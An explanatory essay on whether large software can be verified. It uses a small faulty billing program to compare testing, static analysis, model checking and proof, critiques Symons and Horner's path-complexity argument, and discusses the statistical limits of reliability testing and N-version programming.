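# Whether complex software can be verified, and what the answer means for AI systems

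## What it means to verify software

Software verification means showing that a program satisfies its specification, a statement of what the program must do. Aircraft, reactors, banks and hospitals run on software, so it matters whether anyone can verify programs of realistic size. Some philosophers and engineers argue that nobody can, because a large program can take more routes through its instructions than anyone could test (the number of routes is its path complexity). They infer that neither science nor engineering can establish that such a program is reliable. Others reply that engineers already verify substantial programs, by proof as well as by testing. The dispute also bears on AI systems, whose behaviour is learned from data and often has no written specification.

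Part of the disagreement comes from words that people use loosely, and a very small program is enough to fix their meaning.

### A program with one fault

Suppose a shop takes a tenth off large orders. The specification is this: multiply the price of an item by the number ordered; if the result is £100 or more, subtract a tenth, dropping any fraction of a penny from the discount. A programmer, working in pence, writes:

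```
def bill(price, quantity):
    total = price * quantity
    if total > 10000:
        total = total - total // 10
    return total
```

(The double slash divides and throws away the remainder.) The third line has "greater than" where it needs "greater than or equal to", so an order of exactly £100 gets no discount. If prices run from 1p to £100 and quantities from 1 to 100, there are a million possible orders, of which 13 come to exactly £100. The program bills the other 999,987 correctly.

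The wrong symbol is a fault, a defect that is in the program whether or not it ever shows. A failure is an event, such as a till charging £100 for four items at £25 when the specification requires £90. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, add an intermediate term, error, for a wrong state inside the system. Here the error is the undiscounted total in memory just before the bill prints. A fault is dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the outside world. The paper's definition of failure is slightly wider than the one used here, since it also includes cases in which the program obeyed its specification but the specification was inadequate.

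Those cases belong to validation rather than verification. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, describe verification as comparing two descriptions with each other, such as a program and its specification. Validation compares a description, or the finished system, with what people actually need. If the shop's owner had wanted the discount to depend on a customer's spending over a month, the program could satisfy its specification and still be the wrong program. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, gives a more serious example, in a version he admits is simplified. An Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in 1993 had software to stop the pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. The written requirement was to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so the software, as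 required, kept reverse thrust off while the aircraft ran past the end of the runway. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, judges that wrong requirements seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems.

Software is correct only relative to a specification that somebody wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* draws on the philosopher Raymond Turner's idea that a description becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If the two disagree, the artefact is at fault and has to be fixed, whereas a mismatch between a model and the thing it describes is a reason to change the model. Turner concedes that this is an idealisation. People do rewrite specifications, for instance when they discover that the text never captured what the client wanted.

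Anyone who tests the billing program needs a way to tell a right bill from a wrong one, which engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. A person with the specification and a calculator can act as the oracle, but someone who misremembers the rule as "over £100" would pass the faulty program even on the 13 orders that expose it. Partial oracles settle only some questions. For example, a tester could check that four items at £25 cost the same as twenty-five items at £4 without knowing what either order should cost. The faulty program passes this check because it overcharges for both orders by the same amount. An even weaker oracle detects only obvious trouble, such as a crash.

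All this is a minor matter for the billing program, but it is the bottleneck for many real systems. In most industrial testing, according to Barr and colleagues, the tester has no formal specification or automated partial oracle and has to check outputs by hand. Yet of the 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, only 56 dealt with what to do when no automated oracle exists.

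### Four ways of gaining confidence

A careful reader can find the fault in five lines of code without any special method, but the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones around the world, is too long to check that way. Its source tree had 41,605,120 lines in November 2026, of which 31,417,938 were code rather than blank lines or comments, according to a count by the site Phoronix reported in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). A reader who spent ten seconds on each line of code and never slept would need about ten years. Developers would also keep changing the code during that time. They added nearly half a million lines of code in a single merge window, the period of about two weeks in which they accept new work for a release, and those lines alone would take the same reader about eight weeks. Wallen, in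 *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, attributes part of the growth to AI-generated changes. Engineers have four main ways of gaining confidence in software this large, and they often combine them.

Testing is the most familiar method. Testers run the program on chosen inputs and use an oracle to judge each output. Two tests of the billing program, with orders of £50 and £150, execute every line and take the branch both ways, but find no error. A thousand orders drawn at random from the million have only about a 1.3 percent chance of including one of the 13. Jackson points out that software is not continuous, so success on one input does not show that the program will succeed on a neighbouring one. The billing program is right at £99.99 and £100.01 but wrong at £100. He also quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence.

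There is one exception to Dijkstra's rule. Running every possible input would amount to a proof by cases, which Pezzè and Young accept as a perfectly legitimate proof. With a million orders and a reliable oracle this is easy. It stops being easy almost at once. Their example is a program that only adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each. It has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and at a billion tests a second the job would take some 585 years. (They give 30,000 years, having overestimated 2<sup>64</sup> by a factor of about fifty. The conclusion survives the correction.)

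Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. A typical check is whether every variable receives a value before the program uses it. No tool can answer this exactly for every program, because no tool can always determine which routes through the text a run could take. Java's designers therefore made the rule stricter. A Java compiler rejects a program if any route reaches a variable that has no value, even if no run could follow that route. The rule excludes every program that could use a variable without a value, but it also excludes some harmless ones. Pezzè and Young call a technique pessimistic if it can reject good programs and optimistic if it can accept bad ones; testing is the standard optimistic technique. Pessimistic techniques can raise false alarms, and a person can pick the real faults out of a few of these but not out of thousands. A general-purpose check of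 this kind would also find nothing wrong with the billing program, because the mistaken symbol is valid code.

Model checking is an automatic search through all the states of a finite model for one that violates a stated property. It is especially useful when several processes run at once. Suppose two customers pay for the last item in stock at the same moment. For each customer, the shop's computer reads the stock level and, if it is at least one, completes the sale and writes a lower figure. The two reads and two writes can interleave in six ways. In two of them, the computer finishes with one customer before starting on the other, and the shop sells the item only once. In the other four, both reads come before either write, and the shop sells the same item twice. Those four orders may be so rare in practice that months of testing never produce one, but a model checker examines all six.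 *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business have used formal specification and model checking on critical systems since 2011. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) describes TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport developed, as central to that approach. The search covers only the model, so somebody still has to check that the real system behaves like it.

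Formal proof deals with all inputs together, by reasoning about symbols in place of particular numbers. It needs a formal statement of the claim, a formal description of the program, and a derivation of the claim from the description that a machine can check. For the billing program the claim is that, whatever the price and quantity, the output is the total less a tenth when the total is at least 10,000 pence, and the plain total otherwise. The program branches, so the proof has two cases:

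- The total is greater than 10,000. The program subtracts a tenth, as the claim requires, and this case is finished.
- The total is not greater than 10,000. The program leaves it alone, which is right only if the total is below 10,000. But it might equal 10,000, and nothing in the program excludes that.

The attempted proof fails at the fault. Once the symbol is corrected, the second case can be proved too, and the result holds for a million orders or infinitely many. Rushby notes that the claims engineers prove this way range from the absence of certain run-time errors to full conformance with a detailed specification. All such proofs are about a mathematical description, and how much they establish about a physical machine is disputed.

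### Three standards

Someone who denies that complex software "can be verified" may be denying any of three claims. These claims differ so much in strength that an argument can be conclusive against one and irrelevant to another, so the only fair way to judge each argument in the sections ahead is against the claim it addresses.

The most ambitious standard is a general method, a single procedure that takes any program and any specification and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program satisfies the specification. Pezzè and Young conclude from Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation that every technique must fail to give a correct answer in finite time for at least one program. It does not follow that a technique fails on most programs, or on any program that somebody cares about, although they add that failure is common in practice. The billing program is not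 one of the hard cases, since a two-step proof settles whether it meets its specification.

Certainty about one given program requires less, because the engineer may choose the program, write it with the proof in mind, and use any argument that works for it. The engineer's goal is correctness, which Pezzè and Young define as "absolute consistency with a specification, always and in all circumstances". In 2008 they held that engineers almost never achieve this for a complete specification of any substance. Certainty about a single property can be much easier to reach. For example, one can prove that the faulty billing program, even with its fault, never charges more than price times quantity, which is enough if the shop's owner worries only about overcharging.

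The last standard is justified confidence that a given program fails no more often than a stated rate in a stated use. Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and the billing program gives the same answer to the same order every time. Rushby explains that failure is certain once the right circumstances arise, but those circumstances have a probability. Engineers call the probability distribution of a program's inputs in real use its operational profile. If all million orders are equally likely, the billing program fails on about one order in 77,000. In a shop where one order in fifty is for four £25 gift cards, it fails on at least one in fifty. The code is the same in both cases, so a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated use.

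The word "justified" matters as much as the number. If a shop sold only £30 items, it would never take an order for exactly £100, and the fault would stay dormant. But an owner who hadn't checked this would have no grounds for relying on the program. Jackson's definition requires such grounds, so a system is not dependable merely because it never fails, just as a download from an unknown website is not safe merely because it happens to carry no virus. Avižienis and colleagues likewise define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". Their working criterion is that failures be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

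Because some failures are more serious than others, a single overall failure rate is seldom enough. A radiotherapy machine, one of Jackson's examples, may sometimes be out of service but must not give a patient an overdose, so a sensible requirement would set very different limits for the two failures. How low a limit anyone can confirm by running a program is a statistical question, and the strictest limits are hard to confirm this way.

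A program can meet this standard without being certain to work correctly. One order for £100 proves that the billing program is incorrect. If the shop with the evenly spread orders can tolerate one wrong bill in 10,000, the program is still good enough for that shop, and the 13-in-a-million calculation is the evidence. The program is not good enough for the shop with the gift cards.

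## The argument from the number of paths

The simplest argument that nobody can verify a large program is based on counting the routes through it. The philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner applied this argument to science, where researchers now depend on programs to run simulations and analyse data. *Software Intensive Science* (Symons and Horner 2014) starts from the idea that scientists should know the distribution of their methods' errors, meaning how often the methods go wrong and in what ways. It argues that no effective method will reveal this distribution for a program of more than a few hundred lines. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that always finishes and always gives the correct answer.

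### From branches to 300 lines

Every general-purpose programming language must have a way to say "if this holds, do that", and each such branch splits the possible paths of a run in two. The billing program has one branch and therefore two paths, one with the discount and one without. Adding a second branch after the first makes four paths, and a third makes eight. Symons and Horner measure a program's path complexity by counting the paths on its control-flow graph, a diagram of which instructions can follow which. They estimate that real programs have about one two-way branch in every ten lines. A program of M lines with a branch every N lines has a path complexity of 2<sup>M/N</sup>.

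Symons and Horner's main example is a program with 1,000 lines, so it has 100 branches and 2<sup>100</sup> paths, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Suppose a tester could devise, run and judge one test every second, a pace no human could keep up. They put the lifetime of the universe at about 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, so testing every path would take 10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>13</sup> lifetimes. (With less rounding, and a universe 13.8 billion years old, the figure is closer to 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>.) They say almost all modern scientific programs are much longer than this example, with more than 50,000 lines.

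People usually get round this difficulty by sampling, as pollsters do. Symons and Horner accept that a sample of about 100 is typically enough in sciences that use no software, but they deny that it is enough for programs. Standard statistical methods require errors to behave like a random variable, and in their view the branching in programs means that this can't be assumed. They add that even if the methods did apply, the necessary sample would grow exponentially with the number of paths, from 100 for one path to 10,000 for two. For a program with 10<sup>8</sup> paths, the sample size would be a number about 200 million digits long. That is the sample needed to estimate the shape of the whole error distribution. Estimating only a single failure rate takes a far smaller sample, provided that failures in use can be treated as random.

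Symons and Horner conclude that if statistics cannot help, the only known way to find the error distribution is to test every path. They set the practical limit at 10<sup>8</sup> paths, which they equate with 300 lines of code and with five to ten years of testing, about as long as a scientific project can expect funding. But 300 lines contain 30 branches, which give 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>9</sup>, paths. At one test a second, testing them all would take 34 years. Five to ten years would be enough for a program of roughly 270 to 280 lines. The error does little harm to the argument because every ten extra lines double the work, so a tenfold change in the number of paths shifts the limit by only about 30 lines.

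Symons and Horner use the limit to divide science in two. They call a field software-intensive if it needs a program with at least 10<sup>8</sup> paths. Newton's theory of motion, viewed as a procedure, has a path complexity of one.

### Faster machines

Symons and Horner argue that computers cannot solve the problem by doing the testing, because the software that runs the tests is another program that somebody has to test, and no general way exists of producing such software automatically. In a later article, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, they grant for the sake of argument that testing can be fully automated. They imagine a tester limited only by the time light takes to carry each result across one metre, about three billionths of a second. The 1,000-line program would still take some 10<sup>4</sup> lifetimes of the universe to test. Extra speed helps so little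 because the number of paths keeps doubling as a program gets longer. A machine that runs a million tests a second instead of one can handle a program only about 200 lines longer.

Running the tests in parallel looks more promising. Symons and Horner concede in a footnote to their 2014 article that a large enough parallel machine could run all the tests in the time one takes, but they treat this as a special case. In their later article they add that people would still have to define the tests and judge the results, that all the results would have to be sent to one place, and that nobody can split a large climate simulation into anything smaller than an entire run. The climate example seems beside the point, since a tester would give each machine a whole run. The shortage of machines is a better objection. A billion machines, each running a billion tests a second, would take about 40,000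 years to test every path in the 1,000-line program and 41 million years for one of 1,100 lines. A million-line program has about 10<sup>30,000</sup> paths, and the known universe has fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> particles, by the estimate that Symons and Horner cite.

Software testers have long accepted that nobody will test every path of a large program. In *The Art of Software Testing*, Myers (2012) describes a program of only 10 to 20 lines that has about 10<sup>14</sup> paths, because it contains a loop that can repeat up to 20 times, with five possible routes on each pass. Myers estimates that testing all the paths, at five minutes each, would take a billion years.

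For a program of that length, Symons and Horner's formula gives no more than four paths. Because the formula leaves out loops, its count can be far too low. The count can also be far too high, because the formula assumes that branches come one after another. If a program has a chain of 100 questions and asks each one only when the answer to the one before was no, it has 100 branches but just 101 paths. The formula is therefore best read as illustrating how fast paths can multiply. The harder issue is whether knowing a program requires testing all of them.

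### A tested path can still be wrong

Testing every path can still miss faults, as the billing program's £50 and £150 orders showed. A subtler fault went unnoticed for many years in binary search, the standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle, it adds the positions of the first and last remaining items and halves the sum.

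That line fails on very long lists, as Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explains. The whole numbers that Java programs ordinarily use cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger, it overflows, which means that it wraps round to a negative number. Compare two searches:

- A list has 16 items at positions 0 to 15, and the target is at position 11. The program looks at position 7, finds a value that is too small, and keeps positions 8 to 15. It adds 8 and 15, halves the result, drops the fraction and finds the target at 11.
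- A list has 1.6 billion items, and the target is at position 1,199,999,999. The program looks at position 799,999,999, finds a value that is too small, and keeps positions 800,000,000 to 1,599,999,999. The sum should be 2,399,999,999, but the computer gets −1,894,967,297. Half of that is not a position in any list, and the program crashes.

Up to the crash, both searches follow the same path. A tester who marked that path as tested after trying the short list would have missed the fault. Bloch wrote the version in Java's standard library, which contained the fault for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The fault had also gone unnoticed for two decades in Jon Bentley's textbook version, which he had proved correct and tested.

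*The Art of Software Testing* gives two more reasons why a program can pass a test of every path and still be wrong. The programmer may have written the wrong program, such as one that sorts a list in descending order when the specification calls for ascending order. Or the programmer may have left out a required branch, which a test of the program's existing paths would not cover.

In their later article, Symons and Horner reply to a reviewer who suggested counting possible inputs instead of paths. They say that inputs matter only if they affect the path. The two searches are a counterexample, since one works and the other crashes although their paths are the same until the crash. A sceptic may welcome this, because it makes testing even weaker than Symons and Horner supposed. But it also undermines their boundary, because the billing program has only two paths and testing both can still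 miss its fault.

### Paths that nobody needs to test

Testing every path is also often unnecessary. No run can take many of the paths on a control-flow graph, because the branches depend on one another. Suppose a program compares an order's total with £1, then £2, and so on up to £100, and adds a loyalty point each time the total is higher. Its graph has 100 branches in a row and so 2<sup>100</sup> paths. But a total above £50 is also above every smaller amount, so the number of successful comparisons determines the path, and only 101 paths can occur. *The Art of Software Testing* also mentions such dependence, but estimates that it would leave real programs with only "somewhat fewer" paths.

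A program that keeps no memory of earlier runs, and always treats the same input in the same way, can follow at most one path per input. Even if the shop's owner added special offers to the billing program until it had 1,000 lines and 10<sup>30</sup> paths on its graph, there would still be only a million possible orders, and a computer could try them all in seconds.

Even if every path can occur, a proof may cover all of them without examining any one separately. Take a program that reads 100 measurements and replaces each negative one with zero:

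```
if r1 < 0: r1 = 0
if r2 < 0: r2 = 0
...
if r100 < 0: r100 = 0
```

Any combination of the measurements might be negative, so all 2<sup>100</sup> paths are possible. The claim to prove is that no measurement is negative at the end. The program sets the first measurement to zero if it is negative and leaves it alone otherwise. In both cases it ends up zero or more, since no other line changes it. The same two cases prove the claim for each of the other 99 measurements, so 200 short cases cover about 10<sup>30</sup> paths. One more measurement would double the number of paths but add only two cases to the proof.

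Symons and Horner consider a related technique, program slicing, in which a tester looks only at the statements that can affect a chosen variable. They object that slicing still requires testing at least every path in the program. That isn't true in this example, because the slice for each measurement contains one branch, so testing all 100 slices means testing 200 short paths.

The example is easy because the measurements do not affect each other. When each branch depends on what earlier ones did, the cases can multiply again. To keep the proof manageable, somebody then has to find a fact that stays true throughout the run, and they may not succeed. Still, the example shows that having more than 10<sup>8</sup> paths does not by itself make a program's behavior unknowable.

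### The exchange with Angius and Primiero

Two philosophers, Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero, published comments on the 2014 article. In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* (2014), Angius accepts the article's main argument but denies that the limits it describes are unique to software. Testers cannot run every path of a large program, just as physicists cannot observe every case that a law covers. Scientists generalise from a limited number of observations, and philosophers have worried for centuries about what justifies this. Angius draws a similar parallel for formal methods, in which a proof concerns a model of the program just as a physicist's calculation concerns a model of the world. In both cases, somebody has to find out whether the model fits. A companion article by Angius, *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing*, treats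 the claim that a program meets a requirement as a hypothesis, and tests as attempts to refute it.

The comparison with physics is fair up to a point. A physicist who has timed pendulums of two lengths can expect a pendulum of intermediate length to have an intermediate period, but software is not continuous in this way. However, a programmer, unlike a physicist, can read the text that produces the behaviour. Symons and Horner come close to Angius's view in their later article, where they say that people assume, without knowing, that statistics applies to any population nobody has surveyed completely. If so, software differs from other subjects only in degree.

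Angius also argued that effective methods exist, naming static analysers and some kinds of model checking. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agree in part. They say that static analysers are effective for certain classes of error and that programmers use them too little, but that an analyser cannot account for values determined only when the program runs. They also say that model checking is effective for models of software but not for software itself.

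Their point about values is weaker than it looks, because a tool that does not know a value can reason about every value it might have. The overflow in binary search is a good test. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, passes the halving calculation to an automatic solver as a formula in which the two positions can be any numbers of the ordinary size. Without running the search on a single list, the solver reports that the sum can overflow, and gives an example in which both positions are 2,147,483,647. (No Java list has a position that high, so this particular pair could never arise in practice. To exclude it, somebody would have to tell the tool which values are possible. The fault is real all the same, as the list of 1.6 billion items shows.)

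Horner and Symons have a stronger argument about the gap between a model and the program. Some techniques narrow this gap by systematically exploring runs of the program itself. *Between Testing and Verification* describes one of them, dynamic software model checking, as a compromise with weaker guarantees than an interactive proof, but one that takes less effort because more of it is automatic.

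Symons and Horner add two objections to model checking in their later article. One is that a model detailed enough to capture all of a program's branching has at least as many paths as the program. Models can indeed become unmanageably large, a problem called state explosion. But a model checker searches states, not paths. If two paths reach the same instruction with the same stored values, the program can do the same things from there, so the checker needs to continue from that point only once. The number of states may still be enormous, but the number of paths does not determine it.

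Their other objection is that the checking tool is itself a program, so somebody has to verify it with another tool, and so on. Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answer that a proof checker can be relatively small and so easier to verify than most programs. Symons and Horner doubt that any such tool could be small enough. They estimate that software needs about 10<sup>45</sup> paths just to read a program in a suitable language. That estimate supports their doubt only if testing every path is the only way to verify the tool, which is the premise in dispute.

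Primiero's (2014) comment, *On the ontology of the computing process*, is friendlier and more concerned with trust. It suggests that the reliability of software is taking over the role that experts' credibility used to play, as when doctors consult IBM's Watson system about a diagnosis. Primiero warns that the more people trust such a system, the less transparent its use becomes. He also contrasts laws of nature, which describe what people can know about the world, with code, which describes what a particular user can do with it. Horner and Symons resist any suggestion that scientists are giving up objectivity. They reply that path complexity often has a definite value that does not depend on the user, and that the uncertainty comes partly from the lack of a procedure for finding the errors.

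One of Primiero's remarks causes more trouble for the path count than he makes of it. The same problem can have several algorithmic solutions, and conditional statements matter less in some programming languages than in others. They can even disappear. The billing program could do without its "if" and return this instead:

```
total - (total // 10) * (total > 10000)
```

In Python, the language used here, a comparison counts as one when it is true and zero when it is false. The new version gives the same answer as the old one for every order, including the 13 that both get wrong, but it has one path instead of two. Symons and Horner would presumably still count the comparison as a branch, since their definition covers anything equivalent to an "if". But then the number of paths depends on how thoroughly one looks for such equivalents. Adding two numbers by hand requires deciding at every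 digit whether to carry, and nobody would say that each combination of carries needs its own test.

In their reply, Horner and Symons also state their thesis more exactly. Characterising the errors in software means giving all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe their distribution, and "in general" means over all cases of interest. Read this way, the thesis is that no one has a general method for doing this, which they tried to prove mathematically in 2019. A successful proof about one program does not refute the thesis, but the thesis also implies little about any one program. Symons and Horner note that their argument does not show that sciences that use software are less reliable than those that do not.

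Their practical demands are also moderate. They say nobody needs to know how the software that controls a car's airbag behaves above 300 miles an hour, although users should understand that its behaviour there is unknown. But they hold that a pacemaker's makers must test every path, because an untested one might set off a dangerous heart rhythm. They report that typical pacemaker software has very low path complexity by design. This simplicity also makes the software easier to reason about, which matters because its makers must get the values right on each path too.

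## Whether failure rates can be measured by testing

A long series of tests is the obvious way to show that a program fails rarely enough for its use. Symons and Horner doubt that sampling can show this, because they think that when a program has branches, its errors may not behave like a random variable. Specialists in software reliability disagree, although many also think that testing cannot confirm the strictest requirements.

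### Random failures from a fixed program

The billing program always fails on the same 13 orders in a million. Someone who knew the next order could predict with certainty whether the program would fail, but anyone else can only estimate the probability of a failure.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli accept in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software reliability is in one sense meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or does not. But the program's surroundings supply its inputs at random, so its failures also occur at random. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (2024), Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas compare this with a robot hand throwing a die in a closed room. The laws of motion fix the result once the die is released, so an onlooker who filmed the release could calculate it, but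 the result is still random to someone who knows only the range of possible throws.

A program's failures can be treated as a random variable however many branches the program has. In probability theory, a random variable is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the rule can contain any number of conditions. "Win £35 if the ball lands on 17, otherwise lose £1" defines a random variable, and so does "1 if the program bills this order wrongly, otherwise 0".

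### A rule for tests without failures

Suppose a program fails on a random demand (one request for its service) with probability p, and that the outcomes of different demands are independent. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester wants a program that is not good enough to have little chance of passing. If α is the largest chance the tester will accept, n must be large enough that

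(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, so the tester needs about

n = ln(1/α) / p

demands without a single failure. For 99 percent confidence α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. For 95 percent it is about 3.

To support a claim that p is below 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one failure in 10,000 demands, the tester needs 46,050 successes in a row for 99 percent confidence, or 29,956 for 95 percent. A computer could run that many orders through the billing program in a moment. The same reasoning works for a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands. To support a claim of fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour with 99 percent confidence, the tester needs 4.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without failure, or about 525,000 years.

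The 99 percent describes how reliably the procedure rejects bad programs, not the probability that this program is good enough. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe about the program before testing. The procedure can also reject good programs. With evenly spread orders, the billing program is almost eight times better than one failure in 10,000, yet it has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in the 46,050 tests. A tester can decide before testing to allow one failure, but then needs about 66,000 tests for the same confidence.

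IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, contains a table of such numbers, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. At 99 percent confidence the table requires:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
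|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
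| 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> |

Each figure is 4.6 divided by the stricter end of its band. (The reprinted table has 4.6 × 10<sup>5</sup> in the bottom right-hand corner. That must be a slip, because the entry for 95 percent confidence is 3 × 10<sup>6</sup>, and more confidence cannot take fewer hours.)

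The number of successful tests required does not depend on how many paths a program has. A 1,000-line program with 10<sup>30</sup> paths needs the same 46,050 successes as the billing program with two paths, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a large country than for a small one. Symons and Horner call for exponentially growing samples to learn the shape of the whole error distribution, which an engineer does not need in order to measure one failure rate. A sample is random because of how the tester draws it, so a tester who draws orders by lottery does not need to confirm afterward that the sample is random. Symons and Horner require that the tester do so by comparing each member of the sample with all the others, which would take longer than the sampling itself.

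One step in Horner and Symons's argument for testing every path fails, because statistics can be used to bound the overall failure rate. They themselves report in a 2019 article that four decades of studies agree well on average rates of software error. Their thesis about the complete distribution of errors survives, because a bound on the overall rate does not show which inputs fail, and that can matter a great deal to the customer who always orders four £25 gift cards.

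The rule also has strict conditions. The tests must follow the operational profile. In the shop where one order in fifty is for four gift cards, 228 tests drawn at random from the shop's own orders would expose the fault with 99 percent probability, while tests drawn from the evenly spread orders would give a bound that doesn't apply to that shop. The test oracle must detect every failure. If it misses half of them at random, the tester needs twice as many tests, and if it always misses one kind, no number of tests can bound the rate of that kind. The program must also stay the same throughout. According to Ladkin's chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, these conditions are so strenuous that they make the standard's guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software".

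### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers call a requirement ultra-high when the permitted failure rate is so low that testing cannot confirm it in practice. The best-known example is the limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour for systems in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini find this limit reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even at that rate, a single system has about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

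Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> in a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. A system that just met the requirement would run for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours before failing. The expected wait for one failure depends on how many copies the tester runs at once:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
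|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> hours, or 114 years |

A single failure is also too little data for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

These times are so long because the software has to handle so many inputs. A flight-control program may read its sensors ten times a second, and it could fail on any reading. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected time would fall to 16 days. They set such cases aside because real-time control systems receive inputs much more often. But a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency is closer to the once-a-month case, and testers have had more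 success with such systems.

Reliability growth models try to save testing time by learning from repairs, but confirming very low failure rates would still take impractically long. Testers run a program until it fails, programmers fix the fault, and the testers start again. The model fits a curve to the times between failures and extends it to the repaired program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter. Meeting the airliner requirement of 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> failures per input would take 23 repairs, and the last fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take an expected 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the expected wait for the last fault ranged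 from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming that the curve kept its shape far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth finding. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time without a failure, so the failure-free rule applies again from the start.

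### Several versions and a vote

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by installing spares. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the system adopts the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10<sup>12</sup>. Butler and Finelli calculate that this comes to about 10<sup>−8</sup> system failures per hour at one input a second. Under that assumption, a tester could measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and calculate the system's rate from those.

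This result assumes that the versions fail independently. If they don't, the same three versions could give a system that fails with any probability from zero to about one in a hundred each hour. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on only 0.07 percent of the inputs, but two or more versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes, they limited this conclusion to the problem the programmers had solved, but Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed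 it.

Even teams that never speak to each other can produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each version gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. Two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one cause of dependence, alongside programmers making similar mistakes.

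Testing cannot easily show that a given set of versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the tester might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a system failure rate several hundred times too low.

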